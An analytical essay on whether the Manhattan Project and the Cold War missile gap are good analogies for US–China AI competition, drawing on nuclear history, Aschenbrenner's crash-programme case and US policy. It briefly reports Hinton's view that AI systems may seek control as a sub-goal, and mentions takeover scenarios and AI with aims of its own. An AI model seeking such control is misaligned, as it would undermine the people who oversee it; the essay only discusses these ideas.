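# The Manhattan Project and the missile gap as analogies for an AI race

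## The two comparisons and what each is meant to show

The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The missile gap was a false belief, widespread in Washington from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another) than the United States. People now often cite both episodes in arguments about American and Chinese competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually to support opposite advice.

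Those who cite the Manhattan Project tend to want the United States to hurry. In 1942 the US government feared that its enemy would be first with a decisive weapon, spent what the work needed, and had the weapon three years later. They see the country in the same position today. Graylin, who doubts parts of this view, describes it in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as a belief that the race has a finish line, that whoever crosses it first gains a permanent strategic advantage, and that the only rational course is therefore to go as fast as possible while denying China chips and technology. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the White House compared its 2025 Genesis Mission to the same project.

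People cite the missile gap to argue for first checking whether the other side is racing at all. American experts in the late 1950s thought the Soviets were ahead in ICBMs and pressed for a rapid build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the intelligence agencies' 1961 figures, later published by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, of four Soviet missiles at a single site and about forty American ones. The essay warns that talk of an "AI gap" with China could repeat the error.

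The argument depends heavily on what the two countries are supposedly racing towards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, and both a system that can do an accountant's job and one that can run a weapons laboratory might qualify, but only the second would plausibly give its owner a military lead. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A crash programme, or sprint, is a state-backed effort that puts very large resources into one technology to get it as early as possible. The atomic project, for example, cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay.

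An AI takeover scenario is a detailed story, with dates, of how AI systems might come to hold power over humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has given a common reason for taking such stories seriously. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* reports his view that AI systems pursue sub-goals on the way to a final task, and that gaining control is a useful one for almost any task. Other experts see little hard evidence for a danger of that size, and nuclear parallels can distract from more realistic dangers, such as failures of the AI that runs national infrastructure.

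### How an argument from analogy works

People who argue from analogy start with two cases that share known features and infer that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives roughly this form, calling the familiar case the source and the unfamiliar one the target. The similarity gives the conclusion some support but does not make it certain.

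Advocates of speed use the Manhattan Project to argue that a crash programme can secure a decisive technology before a rival has it. They would need separate arguments to show that secrecy works or that soldiers manage scientists well. Advocates of caution use the missile gap to argue that experts with poor information about a secretive rival can badly overrate it.

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recommends a method for judging historical comparisons that the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published in 1986. Before anyone acts on a comparison, the staff list the similarities and differences. May thought that fewer than three of each called for more discussion. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their assumptions, which is a good question to put to anyone who claims that a rival is ahead.

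Such a list is a good start, but counting its entries proves little, because some likenesses and some differences are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an absurd example. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do.

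Philosophers have therefore looked for the differences that matter. Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy fails if the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source. But we can't tell which properties are essential until we know what the argument is for. Paul Bartha's later account deals with this by starting with the source. It first states exactly what connects the shared features to the result there, then asks whether the target lacks any part of that connection. For historical comparisons, the test is whether a difference affects the feature that produced the historical result. If it does, the argument is in doubt however many similarities remain. Otherwise, the argument can survive even an enormous difference.

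Three British court cases illustrate the test. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to examine the contents beforehand. A court later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane. Although a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, the workman had been able to inspect the crane and even knew about the defects, so his case lacked the feature that had made the ginger-beer maker liable.

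The most familiar difference between the nuclear case and AI is that a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, while an AI model is software. This difference undermines the argument that inspectors could police AI as they police nuclear material, because nuclear inspection, where it works, depends on the material being scarce, physical and possible to account for. It does not undermine the argument from the missile gap that Americans may be overrating Chinese AI. The missile estimates went wrong partly because analysts could not see the Soviet force well, and software is probably harder to verify than missiles. This may even strengthen the argument, though analysts who cannot see a rival clearly can also underrate it.

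### Hatz's review and the uses of an imperfect analogy

The two analogies are part of a much wider habit of comparing AI with nuclear technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Elon Musk called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear plants.

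Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that only proposed extending existing agreements or law to particular military uses of AI. These rules tilt the sample somewhat toward writers who find the comparison useful, since someone who thinks it worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear case in depth and then make recommendations from it.

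Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war
- international security and strategy, including deterrence and races
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model
- safety regulation at home, with lessons from nuclear power and nuclear liability law

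She finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a weapon system and has uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race". One of the works, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, safety work can raise overall risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in the model.

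Most of the objections she collects concern differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, people disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Her central finding, which is also her reply to these objections, is that much of the literature uses the analogy in ways that do not require close similarity. The analogy provides concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction and in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. It also provides warnings about what will not work, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because serious people in the 1940s proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

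That is a fair defence of the literature, but it supports the missile gap comparison better than the Manhattan Project one. The Manhattan Project is used to recommend copying a policy that worked in 1942, and Hatz accepts that copying needs close similarity. The missile gap is used to recommend checking claims about a rival, because experts were badly wrong about one in 1959. That recommendation needs much less similarity, and almost any resemblance in the quality of the information would justify a second look.

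Her category of warnings also mixes two kinds of reasoning. The warning that the IAEA model will not work for AI because software is unlike uranium rests on a difference between the two cases. Her other example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infers that rivals will reject similar AI proposals. That inference holds only if a rival would see the offer in the same way. The missile gap is a warning of this second kind, so it also depends on a likeness between the two cases.

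Several of the reviewed works also acknowledge that nobody can rerun 1942 without the crash programme, so any claim about which feature produced the result rests on judgement.

### The case that the domains differ too much

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison as a basis for policy. They give three reasons. First, AI is far more widely applicable than nuclear technology, whose most important geopolitical use is the bomb. Second, a few states can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium from everyone else, but AI has no comparable input. Advanced chips come closest, but smuggling already undermines controls on them, Chinese firms may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Third, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude weapon changes its standing, whereas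 the value of AI rises gradually as its performance improves.

Horowitz and Kahn argue against using the system of treaties and inspections that slows the spread of nuclear weapons as a model for AI. Their point about inputs is strong here, because a cartel needs something to withhold. Their point about degrees is the strongest of the three against the argument for hurrying. If a slightly better AI is only slightly more useful, then being first by six months brings only six months of modest advantage, and the atomic precedent is a much weaker reason to hurry. But Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many advocates of a crash programme have exactly this case in mind, so the disagreement is then about whether such a system is coming and what it would do for its owner. None of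 the three reasons does much to weaken the missile gap comparison, because analysts can overrate a rival in a technology with many uses as easily as in one with a single use.

In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman takes a middle position, finding Cold War strategic thought useful if handled with care. He adds a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects both comparisons. British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 by collecting radioactive traces on paper filters, but nothing comparable will reveal the first superintelligence. A government might not know when a rival had built one, or even be sure that its own laboratories had. He also points out that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that nuclear strategists never had to worry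 about a weapon with aims of its own.

Several participants at a Washington roundtable of over 60 specialists in February 2026 made a more specific complaint about the Manhattan Project comparison. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they said it hides the most important present fact, which is that the US government is neither the sole nor the main builder of frontier models. The report puts the cost of the atomic project at under $50 billion and current AI data-centre investment at over $400 billion. This looks like a serious difference by the test above, because in 1942 the state supplied money that nobody else would have spent, whereas American AI already has enough money.

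Some objections, though, oversimplify nuclear history. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that states had to negotiate it. AI therefore differs less from nuclear technology on this point than critics suggest when they say, as they often do, that only nuclear technology has a hard line between the two.

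### Each episode against its usual moral

The Manhattan Project also involved a mistaken belief about a rival. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and many of the other scientists who pressed for the bomb feared that Germany was building one. According to an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hitler decided against a sprint in June 1942 because his advisers expected a weapon to take three to four years and the war needed the materials and labour elsewhere. The race with Germany therefore had only one serious participant, which is why Haydn Belfield could pair the project with the missile gap in a 2022 essay on mistaken races. According to the *Bulletin* essay, the scientists were still right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. An advocate of speed can use this point to argue that a country that waits for proof that its enemy is racing may get it too late.

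The missile gap can also support the case for overestimating a rival. The error cost the United States money and hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president minutes to decide, but it did not lead to defeat. Someone who believes that coming second to superintelligence would be irreversible can accept every fact about the missile gap and still prefer to overestimate China. American officials also sometimes underestimated the Soviets. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, notes that President Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviets had the bomb well past 1949.

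## The wartime atomic project and the German programme it feared

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a large amount of energy, a process Frisch named fission. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, explains that this alarmed physicists because a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction would produce heat and power if it was controlled, but would be a bomb if it was not.

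Leo Szilard, who had fled Europe for the United States, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were now conceivable and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. Roosevelt did not receive the letter until 11 October, when an economist friend brought it to him. He set up a committee, and in February 1940 the government made its first payment of $6,000 for the work.

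There were good technical reasons for going slowly. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 0.7% of the metal. The two isotopes (forms of one element with different masses) are chemically identical and differ in mass by just over 1%, so separating them is extremely hard. One laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences expected no bomb before 1945, and in July a second panel could not promise any immediate applications.

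British research changed American officials' minds about the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of nearly pure uranium-235. Their estimate of the critical mass, the least that will sustain a chain reaction, was much too low, but their physics was otherwise sound. A British committee code-named MAUD took up the idea and in July 1941 estimated that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, took these findings to the President on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further permission.

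Historians differ on how much that meeting settled. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, saw it as the fundamental decision to proceed. Gosling thinks that no single decision created the project. In his account, a series of small commitments led to Roosevelt's approval of full-scale factories and $500 million on 28 December 1942. In October 1941 Roosevelt had funded research into whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and he could have stopped there. The difference between research and production matters to anyone who cites the project as a precedent, because several countries had research programmes during the war but only the United States went on to production.

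The army joined the project to manage production. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and in September Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command. Within two days he had secured a higher priority for scarce materials and moved to acquire a Tennessee site that his cautious predecessor had put off buying. Scientists, who had run the work until then, now supported a construction enterprise. In December Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended.

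### What made it fast

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress, identifies two features of the bomb project besides money and fear. It had a single clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Federal energy research, by contrast, has had to serve several goals at once and produce things that private buyers want. It was also fairly easy to tell when the bomb project had finished its job, since a test device would either explode or fail.

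The managers also refused to bet on one method. In May 1942 there were four candidates for making bomb material. Three of them separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium:

- gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes that the lighter molecules pass slightly more often
- electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply
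- centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards

The fourth was a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, that would turn common uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that also splits easily. Chemists could then extract the plutonium without separating isotopes. The scientific leaders could not tell which method would work best, so they recommended developing all four for production. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other three to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

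Pursuing both uranium and plutonium was expensive, but it worked. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives the costs and output of each site. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and had made enough material for one bomb by mid-August 1945. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million. Each of its three reactors ran at a nominal 250 megawatts and made about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, for a total of roughly 560 grams a day. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kilograms, or about eleven days' output. The United States therefore spent about three times as much on uranium, the less productive route. An expert review in late 1942 had ranked gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, above the plutonium reactor.

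Wartime priority gave Groves resources that no peacetime laboratory could have had. The Treasury lent over 12,000 tons of silver for magnet windings, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using close to 1% of American electricity. Stine puts the total cost from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million. In its peak year, the project took 1% of federal spending, or 0.4% of gross domestic product. Stine puts that peak in 1946, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay puts it in 1944, which fits the construction record better. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people worked on the project at some point, about one American in 250.

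Most of this money went on factories to make a few dozen kilograms of metal, and very little went on designing the weapon. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists worked out how to make a bomb explode, employed about 2,500 technical staff at its height and had cost some $74 million by the end of 1945, less than 4% of the total.

### The German uranium project

Germany had started early. A group of physicists, informally called the Uranium Club, met in April 1939, and the Army Ordnance Office took over the work when war broke out in September. The project's main aim was to build a reactor. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The Americans used graphite. German physicists found that the graphite available to them absorbed too many neutrons, so in May 1940 the army chose heavy water, whose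 hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. The world's only large source was a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in Norway, which Germany had just occupied.

The turning point came in the winter of 1941–42. In December, with the campaign in Russia going badly, research that would not produce results in time for the war was ordered to stop. The army reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and handed it over to the civilian Reich Research Council. By June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had concluded that a bomb would come too late and take too much from other war production, and he funded the V-2 rocket instead. Popp and colleagues estimate the uranium project's whole wartime budget at about 10 million marks, while the V-2 cost about 2 billion.

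Popp and colleagues use the American figures to test whether Germany could have built a bomb. They rule out a uranium bomb altogether, because Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States and a plant like Oak Ridge would have been an enormous target for bombers. They think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if a crash programme had begun by about mid-1940, though the odds were poor. German industry made about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal in the whole war, while a single experimental reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000. The estimate is a best case based on American records, so the date is rough, but it suggests that the chance had already gone when Speer turned the idea down.

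The Allies repeatedly attacked Germany's supply of heavy water, which came from the Vemork plant in Norway. A British glider raid on the plant failed in November 1942, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside and blew up the cells that made the heavy water. American bombers hit the site that November. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock towards Germany, killing Norwegian passengers. These operations probably set back the German reactor, but Germany had no bomb programme for them to stop. Even at its best rate of 180 kilograms a month, Vemork would have needed almost three years to supply the 6,300 kilograms in one American research reactor, and that reactor was far too weak to make plutonium efficiently.

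Historians still argue about Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist. Mark Walker, the best-known historian of the subject, holds, in his critics' summary, that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. He thinks whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by trying. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. The German army's review of February 1942 drew on some 140 secret papers. Its opening and closing pages praised plutonium as an explosive, but its technical part recorded no work on plutonium or on splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. In 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, an English country house, as they heard about Hiroshima. Popp and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that Heisenberg had never tried to calculate a critical mass.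 Walker attributes Heisenberg's ignorance to temporary confusion.

Heisenberg later said that he had played the bomb down so that Hitler would not order a major effort, and that he had feared the consequences if such an effort failed. This account suited him after the war. He did help block plans to take a cyclotron, which could have made the first traces of plutonium, from Copenhagen to Germany. But reluctance and lack of interest would have left much the same records, and Popp and colleagues admit that the physicists' motives are a matter for speculation.

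How safe the Allies were depends on which side of the dispute is right. If industry was the obstacle, Germany could not have changed course quickly, whatever its physicists thought. If Germany mainly lacked a calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days, one curious physicist could have given the army a serious proposal in 1940. Popp and colleagues give evidence for both obstacles but consider the missing theory more important. The Allies could not have counted on German physicists continuing to overlook the theory.

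### What the Allies knew, and when

In 1941 the Allies knew that fission had been discovered in Berlin, that Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and that a large part of the city's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. From this they could infer something about Germany's capability, but very little about its intentions.

The Americans filled the gap by assuming that the Germans would do as they did. In the *Bush-FDR Letter* of 9 March, Bush (1942) told Roosevelt that the country might already be in a race. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work, and the warning also helped his case for more money. But he was roughly right about the science. In about May 1942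 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig built an experimental pile that gave out more neutrons than they put in, and Fermi's group reached the same stage a month or two later. Compton was wrong to suppose that equal knowledge meant equal effort, as Speer turned to rockets in the same month that Compton gave his warning.

The British had more reassuring evidence. Peierls followed the German physics journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign that a large project was occupying the country's scientists. Popp and colleagues count about 500 wartime German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. In August 1942 Peierls and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the latest issues and found mostly matters of minor importance.

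Some writers claim that the British already knew the German work was still experimental. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) bases this claim on a source at Vemork, who it says had told the British by the summer of 1942 that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. Even if the report is accurate, the inference is weak. Fermi built his reactor that autumn under the stands of a university sports field in Chicago, and a German spy who learned the address might have been wrongly reassured about the American project.

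Preston (2017) argues that fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case drove the Allied effort, and that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. That is fair if knowing means being certain, but by the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat the point as settled while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained.

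Reassuring evidence could hardly meet this standard, because any of it might be a trick. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, considered a uranium paper that two of Heisenberg's co-workers had just published openly. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind. Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance. The Allies could not rule this out, but by that reasoning no number of harmless papers would have been enough to reassure them.

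The Allies settled the question by sending a special unit, code-named Alsos, to follow the advancing armies and seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured documents by candlelight while shells fell on the city, according to Big Think. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the remaining German scientists and materials.

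Some accounts of what Alsos found make the Germans sound more ignorant than they were. The chemist Paul Harteck and his colleagues tried one method of refining uranium-235 from 1939 to 1941 and then moved on to centrifuges, but Big Think says the Germans did not realise how to refine it. According to Time, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons were a hundred years away. That is hard to reconcile with the three to four years that Hitler's advisers expected in 1942.

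### Why the work went on

In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of them that the race had been serious in the early part of the effort. The project did not slow down, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once he thought the German danger had gone.

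Remaining doubts about Germany partly explain this, as does the scale of what the Americans had already built. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project's cost and momentum had ruled out stopping. The United States was also still at war with Japan, which fought on for three months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

But officials had always wanted the bomb for more than protection against a German one. Bush was persuaded in 1941 by the British view that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the outcome of the war, and Groves made the same appeal to DuPont in 1942. The discovery that Germany had no bomb removed the purpose of the work for Szilard and many of the refugee scientists, but the men in charge still had another use for the weapon.

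In 1941 it was reasonable to believe that Germany might be building a bomb, although Germany was not building one. It had the physicists and an army-run uranium project, and even Popp and colleagues, with all the records available, cannot quite rule out that it could have built a few bombs if it had started early. The research that Roosevelt approved that October was an inexpensive response to a serious possibility. The case for building the factories in 1942 was weaker because officials had hardly looked for evidence about Germany, but they were fighting a war and had little time to wait for any. By the end of 1943 the evidence clearly indicated that Germany was not building a bomb, and fear of Germany alone could no longer justify the project's pace.

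The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay suggests that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project and freed its resources for other war production. That may be true of the period before the factories existed. The British assessment of 1943 was correct but had no visible effect on the work, and nobody had said in advance what finding about Germany would be enough to slow the project.

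## The case for a government crash programme to build AGI

The best-known argument for an American crash programme is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their work more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He insists that this is mainly a forecast, but he also wants the project to happen, if possible a couple of years earlier than he predicts, because he thinks that if the government waits until the last moment, other countries will already have stolen the companies' secrets.

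He bases the forecast partly on the early history of the bomb. In his account, a few scientists saw the possibility, officials did little at first, evidence accumulated, and then the government acted all at once. His timeline is slightly too fast, since he dates the full-scale effort to December 1941, a year before Roosevelt approved the factories. He also cites the spring of 2020, when American politicians went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it.

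### Four premises

Even if the government is likely to start such a programme, it doesn't follow that it should. The case for one needs four premises:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that soon follows it, gives its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
2. A hostile rival could get it first.
3. A state effort brings it sooner than private companies would.
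4. The country that gets it first can hold its lead.

Aschenbrenner's companion essay *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that the advantage would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientist, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, he argues, a lead of one to three years would be as great an advantage as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks it might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles before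 the rival could fire them.

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could catch up once its leaders took AGI seriously, though he did not claim that it was ahead or even trying hard. Chinese factories could already make usable AI chips, although Huawei's gave perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of equivalent chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. China had also built about as much new generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he thought it could steal any algorithms it lacked. He admitted that he did not know what the Chinese leadership intended, but recommended that the United States assume a full Chinese effort.

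He says little about whether a state programme would be faster, except that it would pool Western scientists and chips and help to build data centres quickly. Most of his reasons concern control. He thinks no company can protect its model weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone can copy to obtain the model) from Chinese intelligence. He does not want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever made, and he doubts that companies under commercial pressure would slow down when safety required it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) supports him on theft, citing a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. These reasons would hold even if a government project were slower than the companies, so they do not support the third premise.

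Aschenbrenner thinks the lead matters partly because it gives the leader time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, which a country only two months ahead would be afraid to do. The leader could also offer others the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects, much as the United States once offered help with nuclear power. All of this depends on keeping the work from rivals and controlling the AI once it exists, and Aschenbrenner takes neither for granted.

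### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, also proposed a crash programme. The first of that year's key proposals in the USCC's *Recommendations* is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides which government orders suppliers must fill first. Groves had obtained much the same priority for the atomic project in 1942.

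The proposal was short on detail for a programme of this size. Reuters' Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commission stressed partnership between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. The commission also defined AGI unusually strictly, as systems that outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to superintelligence, which makes the claim of decisive advantage more believable but also makes the target much harder to reach than the AGI that many companies have in mind.

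The commission was still asking for the programme in February 2025, when two of its members discussed it with Axios for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). It seems to have dropped the idea from its next annual report. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* has 28 proposals, and none of the first thirteen, which include those on AI chips, mentions an AGI programme. For chips, the commission wanted tracking technology on exports and a rule that Chinese customers could rent time on the best ones but not buy them. It put one recommendation on advanced technology in a classified annex, which may include the AGI programme.

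The language of the race spread to quantum computing. The commission asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and said it "presumes that China is actively racing", probably in secret, to build quantum computers that can break codes. Compton reasoned about Germany in much the same way in 1942.

The commission published its 2026 report on 18 November, according to Japan's Jiji Press. It made 30 recommendations, of which Taiwan's United Daily News highlights those on protecting sensitive data, strengthening chip production and helping Taiwan to resist Chinese pressure. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the commission's finding that China remains well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. These accounts do not mention an AGI programme, but they cover only a few of the recommendations, so the commission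 may still have repeated its proposal for one.

### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

The executive branch adopted the Manhattan Project's name more readily than the proposal. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, creating the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project. Wright's department, which descends from the agency that took over the Manhattan Project's plants, runs the mission.

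The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as building the world's most powerful scientific platform. The department gives researchers money, access to supercomputers and AI models, and help combining these with laboratory data. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on research and development each year, and to do so within a decade. He and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single outcome.

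In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In October the department awarded $159 million to twelve larger projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists several, including a computer simulation of a fusion device, a way of extracting rare-earth metals and a tool for designing enzymes. None of the twelve is an attempt to build AGI, but the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence". A reader who knows the term from Aschenbrenner could easily mistake a particle physics grant for part of a race to dominate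 the world.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* describes the mission's finances in late November 2026. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers of Congress rejected that request, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for work related to the mission. Gil said a shortage of money was limiting the mission's impact. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that he also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

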